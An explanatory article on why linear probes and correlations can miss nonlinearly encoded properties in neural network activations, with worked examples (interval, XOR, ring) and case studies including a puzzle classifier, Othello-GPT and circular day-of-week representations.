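# Autoencoders for finding nonlinearly encoded properties in neural network activations

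## Activations, probes and autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it from the compressed version. Interpretability researchers train autoencoders on the internal states of other neural networks to learn what information those states hold. They usually try simpler tools first, either a correlation coefficient or a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state. These tools work well when a weighted sum can extract the information, but they can miss information that is stored nonlinearly. An autoencoder may still find it because it can combine the numbers in nonlinear ways.

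### Activations and labels

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer consists of units (also called neurons), and each unit takes a numerical value for a given input. The values at one layer for one input form a vector $h \in \mathbb{R}^d$, called an *activation*, where $d$ is the number of units. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one such vector per token, typically with thousands of entries. Researchers often take the vector from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output.

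A *property* is the fact the researcher is looking for, such as "the text names a country". To make a dataset, the researcher collects texts and labels each one 1 if it names a country and 0 if not. The researcher then runs each text through the network, keeping the weights fixed, and records the activation at one chosen layer and token, often the last token. This gives pairs $(h^{(i)}, y^{(i)})$ of activation and label, some of which the researcher sets aside for testing.

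The labels come from outside the network. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function of the text alone, so a feature exists whether or not any model represents it. Whether a model represents a given feature is therefore an empirical question, but a classifier can score well by detecting something else that happens to correlate with the label. For example, if most of the texts in the collection that name a country are news reports, a classifier can score well by detecting news.

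### Correlation and the linear probe

The Pearson correlation compares one unit at a time with the label. For unit $j$ it is

$$r_j = \frac{\sum_i (h_j^{(i)} - \bar h_j)(y^{(i)} - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_j^{(i)} - \bar h_j)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (y^{(i)} - \bar y)^2}},$$

where the bars mark averages over the dataset. It runs from −1 to 1. At either extreme the unit's value and the label lie exactly on a straight line; at 0 there is no straight-line trend, which is a weaker statement than "no relation". Because the coefficient covers a single unit, a property that the network spreads thinly over hundreds of units may correlate only faintly with each of them.

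A *linear probe* pools the units. For a yes-or-no property it is ordinary logistic regression:

$$\hat y = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight per unit, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the weighted sum into a probability. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, $-[y \log \hat y + (1-y)\log(1-\hat y)]$, averaged over the labelled examples. The probe divides the space of activations with one flat surface and predicts "country" on one side of it. The researcher then measures accuracy on the examples set aside for testing.

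The name "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks, and compared them to thermometers that measure a network at many points without changing it.

Researchers prefer linear probes, crude as they are, partly because fitting one is a convex problem. Training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, so an unlucky training run can be ruled out as the cause of a bad score. Another reason is that the network's next layer also begins by taking weighted sums, so it could pick up in a single step any property that a linear probe can read.

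The most important reason is that a more powerful probe, such as a small neural network (MLP), can succeed in two ways. As *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), explains, either the network being studied encodes the property in a complicated form, or the probe works the property out from other information in the activation. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two cases. Barez, Wu and colleagues recommend using the least expressive probe that works, and carefully validating any property that an MLP finds and a linear probe does not.

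Even a linear probe needs a baseline, because untrained layers can make classes easier to separate linearly. When Alain and Bengio probed a network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across its random layers.

Low probe scores are also ambiguous. Barez and colleagues point out that the property may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

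Probing with weighted sums also relies on a conjecture about how networks store information, the *linear representation hypothesis*. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state it as $f(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,a_i$, where the activation for text $x$ is a sum of fixed directions $a_i$, one for each feature, scaled by how strongly the feature applies. The activation for a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon would then include directions for "tennis", each player, "event in England" and so on. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, object that nobody can refute the claim that *some* features work this way, and they state the hypothesis for one model, one location in it, one feature and one distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$. The feature counts as linearly represented there if some weights $W$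 and constant $b$ achieve $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(W h(x) + b,\; y(x))] \le \varepsilon$, where $\ell$ is a measure of prediction error and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance fixed in advance. This version of the hypothesis holds wherever a linear probe succeeds, so it can be true for one property and false for another. The survey lists several failures, including days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

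### The parts of an autoencoder

An autoencoder for activations has two parts. The *encoder* $E$ turns an activation $h$ into a *code*, $z = E(h)$, and the *decoder* $D$ turns the code back into an activation, $\hat h = D(z)$. Training adjusts both together to minimize the average squared reconstruction error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $h$ and $\hat h$.

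Without a further restriction, the encoder and decoder could pass the activation through unchanged, so the designer imposes a *bottleneck* on the code. The code may have only a few dimensions, or it may have many units of which only a few are active at once, as in a sparse autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a natural language autoencoder, which uses an English description as the code.

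An autoencoder is trained without labels. Researchers train a probe to predict a property they have chosen, but they train an autoencoder only to reconstruct activations, so its code represents a property to the extent that this improves reconstruction. They look for the property in the code after training.

The usual score for reconstruction is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, define it as

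$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1. An autoencoder that ignores its input and always outputs the mean scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

For example, suppose a layer has two units and the dataset holds four activations: (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 2). The mean is (2, 1), and each activation lies at a squared distance of $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$ from it. The encoder keeps only the first value, so the code is a single number. The decoder restores that value and always fills in 1 for the second. Every reconstruction has a squared error of 1, so the FVE is $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$.

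Suppose the second unit takes the value 2 exactly when the text names a country. The code has lost that property entirely, even though the FVE is 0.8, while a linear probe on the original activations would find it easily. FVE weights variation by its size, so discarding a property that changes the activation only a little lowers FVE only a little.

The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained reached an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8. Such figures are hard to compare across papers because, as the interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim has pointed out, researchers compute explained variance in at least three ways. The formula above divides the average error by the average variance. Two widely used software packages instead took the ratio for each activation and averaged the ratios, which gives extra weight to activations close to the mean. A third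 method computes a score for each dimension and averages the scores. When Heimersheim corrected the calculation in one of his own experiments, one result dropped from 0.80 to 0.72 with no change to the reconstructions.

### Present, accessible, used

"The network knows that the text names a country" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

A property is *present* in an activation if any method could in principle recover it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to a printout of the image file in hexadecimal digits. The digits contain the information needed to identify the lion, but a person reading them could not recognize it quickly. Presence is easy to establish. The raw text given to a language model already contains every fact that anyone can work out from it, so showing that an activation still contains one of those facts provides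 little evidence of what the network has done with it.

A property is *accessible* to a given class of probe if some probe of that class can recover it. The claim is incomplete until it names the class. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, Alain and Bengio found that the error of linear probes for the image's category fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. No information about the image can have arrived along the way: by a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, each step of processing can only preserve or lose information about the original input. What improved was the form. (Some of the early layers' poor showing may come from the method, since the probes saw each channel of the layer only as an average over regions of the image.)

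Garg and colleagues quantify the gap between a feature being present in a layer and being linearly readable from it. They consider a layer that stores $m$ features as directions, as the linear representation hypothesis says, with at most $k$ of them active in any one text. A nonlinear decoder can recover every feature exactly from on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ units. Linear probes need at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$ units to recover every feature within a fixed tolerance. The difference comes from interference between features. When a layer holds more features than it has units, their directions overlap, so the weighted sum used to read one feature also picks up a little of the others, and these errors add up across the $k$ active features. Because few features are active, a nonlinear decoder can instead search for the sparsest combination that would produce the observed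 activation.

So a network can store features linearly, as directions, and linear probes may still be unable to recover some of them. Adding a bias to the weighted sum and applying a nonlinear function, as logistic regression does, helps little because the same kind of lower bound applies. A probe is usefully called a *nonlinear probe* only if it combines activation values with one another in a nonlinear way.

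A property is *used* if the network's later computation depends on it. Lee and colleagues distinguish two steps, from the input to the activation and from the activation to the output. Probes examine only the first. To test the second, a researcher has to intervene by altering the activation to change the property and checking whether the output changes to match.

A network may not use information that a probe can read from its activations, and it may use information that a probe cannot read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of object tokens with those from another image flipped the predicted count, so the network depended on them there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, but replacing those activations had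 no effect on the prediction. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a language model gave the wrong answer, a linear probe on its final layer identified the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, which is 37 times the chance rate.

In the middle layers of the counting networks, probes recovered little about the count, even though the activations there drove the prediction. Those tokens may have carried only intermediate signals from which later layers computed the count, or they may have carried the count itself in a form the probes could not read. A researcher using only a linear probe could not distinguish between these explanations and would record the property as missing in both cases.

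Can an autoencoder find properties that a linear probe misses? If such a property appears in the autoencoder's latent code, is that a finding about the network or about the autoencoder?

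## What linear probes and correlations cannot detect

A linear probe on a single unit can only predict that a property holds above some threshold, or below it. This fails when the property holds only in the middle of the unit's range. Suppose the unit's value $x$ is uniform on $[-2, 2]$ and the property holds when $|x| < 1$. The value of $x$ fully determines whether the property holds, but every threshold leaves examples with and without the property on at least one side.

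### An interval on one unit

Half the examples have the property, and their average value of $x$ is 0. The other half lie between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and their average is also 0. For a yes-or-no label $y$, the covariance depends only on the difference between these two averages, the class means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, y) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $p$ is the share of examples with the property. The covariance is therefore 0, and so is the Pearson correlation.

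The square of the unit's value correlates strongly with the property. The average of $x^2$ is 1/3 for examples with the property and 7/3 for the rest, so the covariance is $\tfrac14(\tfrac13 - \tfrac73) = -\tfrac12$. Dividing by the standard deviations, 1.19 for $x^2$ and 0.5 for the label, gives a correlation of about −0.84. A threshold on $x^2$ separates the two groups perfectly, and the correlation falls short of −1 only because $x^2$ also varies within each group.

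Researchers often score probes by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the AUC as the probability that a random example with the property gets a higher score than a random example without it, with ties counting half. If $x$ itself is the score, an example from the middle always scores higher than one from the left end and lower than one from the right end, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as for random scores.

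A single threshold can still reach 75% accuracy. The rule "the property holds when $x > -1$" is right for the middle half of the examples and for the quarter to the left of it. A researcher who saw only that accuracy might conclude that the unit encodes the property linearly but noisily. The AUC, by contrast, accounts for every threshold, including bad ones such as $x > 1$, which is right only 25% of the time.

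Logistic regression may not find the 75% threshold either. On the full distribution, it learns a weight of zero and predicts a probability of one half for every example. On a finite sample, the weight $w$ and the intercept $b$ both differ slightly from zero by chance, so the boundary at $-b/w$ can fall almost anywhere and the accuracy can be anything from 25% to 75%.

Accuracy also depends on how common the property is. If one text in ten names a country, always answering "no" scores 90%, while a constant score always has an AUC of 0.5. He and colleagues point out that a linear score can have an AUC other than 0.5 even when the class means are equal. Suppose $x$ is always 0 when the property holds, and otherwise is −1 three times out of four and 3 one time in four. Both means are 0, yet the AUC of $x$ is 0.75. Logistic regression fitted fully to those data would still output a constant, so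 its AUC on them would be exactly 0.5.

### Why equal class means defeat logistic regression

Logistic regression with an intercept learns zero weights exactly when the two class means are equal. The proof needs only the gradient of the loss. For activations $h$ with many units, the average cross-entropy $L(w, b)$ has the derivatives

$$\nabla_w L = \mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(w \cdot h + b) - y)\,h\big], \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(w \cdot h + b) - y\big].$$

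Set $w = 0$. The probe now predicts the same probability $\sigma(b)$ for every example, and the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero when that probability equals $p$. At this point the gradient for the weights is

$$\nabla_w L = \mathbb{E}[(p - y)h] = p\,\mathbb{E}[h] - \mathbb{E}[yh] = -\mathrm{Cov}(h, y) = -p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

If the class means are equal, the gradient at $w = 0$ is zero, and because the loss is convex, no other weights can achieve a lower loss. Other weights can have the same loss if some weighted sum of the units is constant over the dataset, but they give the same constant prediction. If the means differ, a small step from zero in the direction $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ lowers the loss, so training does not end at zero weights. Adding the usual squared penalty on the weights does not change these results, because its gradient is also zero at $w = 0$.

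Without the intercept, the gradient at zero weights would be $\mathbb{E}[(\tfrac12 - y)h]$. If both classes have mean $\mu$, this equals $(\tfrac12 - p)\mu$, where $p$ is the fraction of examples with $y = 1$. It is usually nonzero when one class is more common, so the probe would learn weights that only make up for the missing intercept.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves a more general version for any number of classes and any loss that is convex in the prediction. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every activation with the mean of its class cannot raise a linear predictor's average loss. If all the class means are equal, the predictor then gives the same output every time, so its loss on the original activations is no lower than that of a constant prediction. Accuracy is not a convex loss, which is why a threshold could still reach 75% in the interval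 example.

Linear probes and single-unit correlations both fail exactly when the class means are equal. Every unit then has zero correlation with the property, and the probe learns nothing. Pooling thousands of units helps if each correlates weakly with the property, but not if every correlation is exactly zero.

The *LEACE* paper also gives a formula for the smallest edit to activations that makes the class means equal. He et al. applied it to the outputs of four image-recognition models, for 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. In all four models, they could still detect the erased attribute among photographs that shared the same value of the other attribute. In hospital chest X-rays of patients with the same diagnosis, they could still tell from the edited vectors whether a patient had a chest tube. The edit had removed the overall difference in means but left a relation between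 the vectors and the erased attribute that depended on a second attribute.

### XOR and the ring

Exclusive or (XOR) is the extreme case of such a dependence. Let two units $a$ and $b$ each take the value 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the property hold when exactly one of them is 1. The property then holds for (0, 1) and (1, 0) but not for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both groups have the mean (½, ½), so each unit's correlation with the property is 0 and logistic regression gives both units zero weight. The best straight line classifies three of the four combinations correctly.

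Because the label equals $a + b - 2ab$, a linear probe can read it exactly if it also receives the product $ab$. An MLP can compute the label from $a$ and $b$ alone with two hidden units that use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ equals the label in all four cases. Success with either probe is therefore ambiguous, since the network may have stored only $a$ and $b$, with the probe combining them.

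The ring example extends the interval example to two units. Examples with the property lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and an equal number without it lie on a circle of radius 2, so both groups have their mean at the origin. The best straight line is tangent to the inner circle. It puts all of that circle and two thirds of the outer one on the same side, so it classifies 67% of examples correctly. The sum of squares $h_1^2 + h_2^2$ separates the groups perfectly, because it is 1 for one group and 4 for the other. With spheres of the same two radii in a layer of thousands of units, the best flat boundary classifies only about 58% correctly.

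Linear scores do badly on the interval, XOR and the ring because, in each case, both classes are symmetric about the same centre. With any weighted sum, a random positive example is therefore as likely to score above a random negative one as below it, so the AUC is always 0.5.

### A classifier with two properties on one axis

A small network trained for a 2026 competition stores "the text names a country" in much the same way as the interval example. BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, trained the network for its *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* to predict eight yes-or-no features of short texts. It told entrants that one layer represented seven of the features as directions and the eighth in some other way, and asked them to identify and explain the exception.

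In the network, a pretrained text encoder produces 384 numbers, which a five-layer MLP turns into eight probabilities. The features include whether the text is a question, mentions food or names a country, and the network gets each right more than 95% of the time. The layer in question has 64 units.

One entrant fitted a logistic regression and a small MLP to the activations for each feature. For seven features both probes reached an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", logistic regression scored 0.487 and the MLP 0.987.

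The gap showed that an MLP could recover the property, but not how the layer encoded it. The entrant started with the simplest explanations:

- **A combination of two other features.** None of the 63 combinations tried (XOR, AND and OR for every pair) matched the country label on more than 51.2% of texts.
- **A cluster around a different mean.** Assigning each activation to the nearer class mean was right 49.5% of the time.
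- **The length of the activation vector.** Activations for texts that name a country tended to be shorter, and length alone gave an AUC of 0.79.
- **A quadratic boundary.** The entrant took the eight directions in which the activations varied most and gave a logistic regression the squares and products of the values along them. The AUC rose to 0.973.

The coefficients of the squares and products form a symmetric matrix $A$, which contributes $h^\top A h$ to the score. This term is a sum of squared projections onto the eigenvectors of $A$, weighted by the eigenvalues. One eigenvalue, −8.47, was more than three times the size of the next. Because it was negative, the score for "country" fell as an activation moved away from zero in either direction along that eigenvector. The eigenvector had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the linear probe's direction for "food". On its own, the squared projection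 onto the food direction predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976.

The network therefore uses one axis for two properties. The sign of the projection indicates food, and a projection close to zero indicates a country. Texts with neither lie at one end of the axis, followed by texts with only a country, texts with both, and texts with only food. The four groups were about equally common in the data, with 365 to 386 texts each, so the shared axis does not arise because food and countries tend to appear together.

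This is stronger evidence than the MLP's score alone, because the entrant obtained the food direction from a probe for a different property, and a probe on a squared projection has almost no capacity to learn the answer by itself. The network can also compute its prediction for "country" only from these 64 numbers, so its later layers must extract the property from them. But BlueDot trained the network for a puzzle, so it doesn't show how common such encodings are in language models.

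### Superposition and linearly stored features

A linear probe can also fail on a feature that the network stores linearly. Suppose a single unit stores two features by adding 1 when the first applies and 2 when the second applies, and that no text has both. The unit's value, $f = 1 \cdot z_1 + 2 \cdot z_2$, is linear in the features and is always 0, 1 or 2. The first feature is present at 1 and absent at 0 and 2, so no single threshold separates the two cases. If 0 and 2 are equally common, the unit's mean value is 1 whether the first feature is present or absent. A nonlinear decoder can recover both features by relying on the fact that at most one is active.

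Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, describe the general effect: a flat boundary between feature values can become curved when the network compresses the features into fewer dimensions. They also warn that a probe can be perfect on its training data and fail on new combinations of features. In the example above, if no training text has the second feature, a threshold of ½ detects the first one perfectly in training, but the probe then classifies every new text with the second feature as having the first.

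Overlapping directions alone do not make a linear probe fail. Garg and colleagues describe two units that store "cat" and "happy" along overlapping directions. A probe for "cat" can remove the interference by using weights at a right angle to the "happy" direction. But when a layer has more features than units, generally no set of weights is at a right angle to all the other features' directions.

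This is the source of the gap between decoders that Garg and colleagues proved, with a nonlinear decoder needing on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ units and a linear one nearly $k^2$, for $m$ features of which at most $k$ are active. Suppose each feature has a direction $a_i$ of length 1, and the probe for a feature uses that same direction as its weights. Its reading is

$$a_i \cdot h = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(a_i \cdot a_j).$$

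The error stays below $\varepsilon$ for any $k$ active features if every overlap $a_i \cdot a_j$ is below $\varepsilon / k$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ must be on the order of $k^2/\varepsilon^2$, times a factor of $\log m$ because every pair must meet the limit.

Cleverer choices of directions and weights cannot do much better. The strengths of each probe's responses to each feature's direction form a matrix of rank at most $d$. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. Garg and colleagues use this to show that if $d$ is too small, some probe responds by more than $\varepsilon / k$ to at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign, so the probe gives a wrong reading on a text with those $k$ features.

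Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that, with a million features and 100 active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical language model layer has 4,096. These figures come from setting the unknown constants in the two formulas to 1, so they show the scale of the difference between nonlinear and linear recovery rather than exact requirements.

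The quadratic dimension requirement also applies to the worst case, where linear decoding must work for every possible combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks instead how many dimensions are enough for a given combination with high probability. When directions are random, some overlaps are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. Their sum grows like $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$, so on the order of $k \log m$ dimensions are enough for linear decoding.

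In a layer of 4,096 units with 100 active features of strength 1, the interference in one reading has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{100/4096} \approx 0.16$. A threshold halfway between 0 and 1 is 3.2 standard deviations from either, so by a normal approximation the probe gives a false positive on about one in 1,500 texts that lack the feature. Its AUC would be excellent, but if only one text in 10,000 has the feature, the probe gives about seven false positives for every correct detection.

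Superposition with random directions is therefore unlikely to lower a linear probe's AUC to 0.5, the value it had for "country". It is more likely to cause false alarms on rare features and errors on particular combinations of features. But directions in trained networks are not random. Vompa notes that features such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, which helps when they occur together but makes "Christmas in July" harder to read.

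### Measures of nonlinear dependence

Some statistical measures, unlike the Pearson correlation, respond to any kind of dependence. One of them, *distance correlation*, compares pairs of examples. For each pair, the researcher calculates the distance between the two activations and the distance between the two labels, which gives two tables. After centring both tables so that every row and column averages zero, the researcher multiplies matching entries, averages the products and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. *Asymptotic Distributions of High-Dimensional Distance Correlation Inference* (2019) explains that the true value of the underlying distance covariance is zero if and only if the two quantities are independent. In the interval example, the distance correlation between $x$ and the property is about 0.44, while the Pearson correlation is 0.

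*Mutual information* measures how much knowing an activation reduces uncertainty about the label, $I(h; y) = H(y) - H(y \mid h)$, where $H$ is entropy. It too is zero only when the activation and the label are independent. In the interval example, $x$ determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no property.

Mutual information does not depend on how the network encodes the property, since reversible transformations of the activation do not change it. It therefore measures whether a property is present, even if a given probe cannot access it. The *LEACE* paper uses a related quantity, $\mathcal{V}$-information, which measures only the information that classifiers from a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ can use and is a lower bound on mutual information. In the interval example, the $\mathcal{V}$-information for linear classifiers is 0 bits.

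Both general measures are hard to estimate for activations with many units. The direct way to estimate mutual information is to divide the space of activations into cells and count the labels in each. Even with only two bins per unit, a 64-unit layer has $2^{64}$ cells, about 18 billion billion. If the units vary fairly independently, almost every occupied cell contains a single text, so its label appears completely predictable. The estimate is near its maximum even if the researcher shuffles the labels. A more practical method is to train a classifier and measure how far its cross-entropy on new examples falls below that of a constant guess. But such a classifier is a nonlinear probe, so it may compute the property itself.

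Distance correlation has different problems. *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation and its Applications* (2017) reports that the sample value for two high-dimensional vectors is close to 1, a bias that a corrected estimator removes. The review also reports that the true value approaches 0 when one vector is short and the other is very long, regardless of the dependence between them. This applies when comparing a single label with an activation that has thousands of entries.

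Even after the correction, distance covariance can measure only linear dependence when there are many dimensions and relatively few examples, according to *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* (2019). When many units vary independently, the distances between pairs of activations are all nearly equal, and over such a narrow range distance is almost a linear function of squared distance. With squared distances, the calculation for a yes-or-no label reduces to the difference between the class means, which a linear probe already uses. The paper also examines a test that adds up the distance covariances of individual components, which captures nonlinear dependence one component at a time. Applied to single units, this test would detect the interval but miss XOR, because in XOR each unit on its own is independent of the property.

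## Nonlinear encodings found in trained networks

Outside constructed examples such as BlueDot's classifier, researchers have documented few apparent cases of nonlinear encoding. In most of these, a linear probe can still recover the property if it is trained on suitable labels or uses more than one direction.

Lee and colleagues found 612 papers up to December 2025 that use the term "linear representation hypothesis", 447 of them from 2025. Their survey lists eleven papers with examples that support the hypothesis, including the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and political perspective. Six papers give counterexamples, such as days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral. More than 30 others assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method.

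The six counterexamples refute the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction. They don't show how often linear probes miss a feature, because most researchers never try anything else. The survey also covers only papers that use the term.

In a study covered by the survey, Merullo and colleagues (2025) examined when linear encodings arise. In two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map could turn the activation for a subject into the activation for a related object if the pair often occurred together in the training text, as countries and capitals do. The map failed for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found that models learn both kinds of relation well, so the relations between rarer pairs may be encoded nonlinearly. The survey lists their representation only as "not found".

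### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

The best-known apparent case of nonlinear encoding turned out to depend on the labels. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. The model received only the sequence of moves and learned to predict legal next moves. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

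Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of about 47%. The probes' error rates, in percent, were:

| Layer | Linear probe, untrained network | Linear probe, trained network | Nonlinear probe, untrained network | Nonlinear probe, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
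| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

The random layers of the untrained baseline network preserved some information about the moves, so a nonlinear probe got only about 26% of squares wrong. Training the network lowered the linear probe's error by 5 to 7 percentage points, but lowered the nonlinear probe's error by more than 24 points at layer 7. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

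They also tested whether the network uses this information. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified one square as a different colour, then checked which moves the network predicted. The predictions mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" or "white". A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer, whereas with the old labels they measured about 75% for linear probes and at most 98.7% for nonlinear ones.

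The difference is an instance of XOR. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let $s$ be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then

$$c = m\,s,$$

with 1 for black and −1 for white. If the values of $m$ and $s$ are about equally common and independent, no weighted sum of the two can predict $c$.

A probe in this position can still distinguish empty squares from occupied ones. If it classified every empty square correctly and assigned disc colours at random, it would be right on the 53% of squares that are empty and half of the other 47%, or about 76% in total. This is close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured and the 77–80% in the original study.

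The activations must also contain $s$, since anyone who can recover $c$ and $m$ can multiply them to get it. The MLP probe could therefore have succeeded by combining information about whose disc it was and whose turn it was. Its low error rate showed that the colour could be recovered from the activations, but not that the network had computed or stored it.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network used the new labels by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to its activations. This flipped a square about as effectively as the earlier gradient method, averaging 0.10 wrong move predictions per board compared with 0.12. Without any intervention, the average was 2.72. Linear readability alone would not have established that the network used the labels, since *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a one-layer Othello model also had a linearly readable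 board but did not use it to choose moves.

A failed linear probe may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong label. A researcher can check for this by splitting the data by a second variable and fitting a linear probe to each part. Separate probes for Black's turns and White's turns would have succeeded in Othello-GPT, because "black" and "mine" are the same label whenever Black is about to move. The check works only if the researcher thinks of the right variable.

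Lee and colleagues warn that someone who believes in linear encoding can explain away any counterexample by relabelling the feature afterwards. The Othello relabelling is more convincing because one simple rule covers every square and the resulting directions control the network's moves.

### Days and months on circles

Language models arrange some concepts along curves. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to search for such arrangements in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In each model, they found a plane where the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order, and another where the months do.

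In an idealised version, day $k$ has the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right), \qquad k = 1, \dots, 7,$$

with Monday as day 1. Whether a linear probe on this plane succeeds depends on the property:

- **"The day is Monday."** The probe succeeds, because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the others.
- **"The day is at the weekend."** It succeeds again, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours.
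- **"The day is Monday, Wednesday or Friday."** It fails, because these days alternate with others around the circle.
- **The day's number, from 1 to 7.** The best linear regression explains only 66% of the variance, because Sunday (7) lies next to Monday (1).

A probe on the whole activation may do better, since the other dimensions also carry information. A flat boundary can usually separate seven points in six or more dimensions, however they are divided into two groups.

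The circle is therefore evidence against the idea that every feature is a single direction, but it does not show that linear probes fail. Engels and colleagues similarly call their features linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

They also needed to show that the circle was not just two separate one-dimensional features. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that are either statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, or never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts. A circle doesn't split this way, because however the axes are rotated, one coordinate narrows the other down to at most two values.

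Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the strict definition with two measurements. The first is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, which is near zero if some rotation makes them independent. The second is the largest share of points that fall in a narrow band around a line, which is high if part of the feature is often inactive. The days-of-the-week feature scored higher on the first and lower on the second than typical groups of autoencoder directions, as expected of a genuine two-dimensional feature.

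A circle suits calendar arithmetic because moving forward by a fixed number of days is a rotation. To find the day two days after Saturday, a model can rotate Saturday's point by two sevenths of a turn, which gives Monday without a special rule for the end of the week. If the number of days also varies, the model has to add two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates: $\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that both models use them for calendar arithmetic.

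They also reported that the circle represents time continuously, with "early" and "late" on a given day shifting the activation towards the neighbouring days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found seven separate states instead. They moved an early-layer activation in Llama 3.1 8B around the circle in equal steps. The model's later activations and output changed little near each day and quickly between days.

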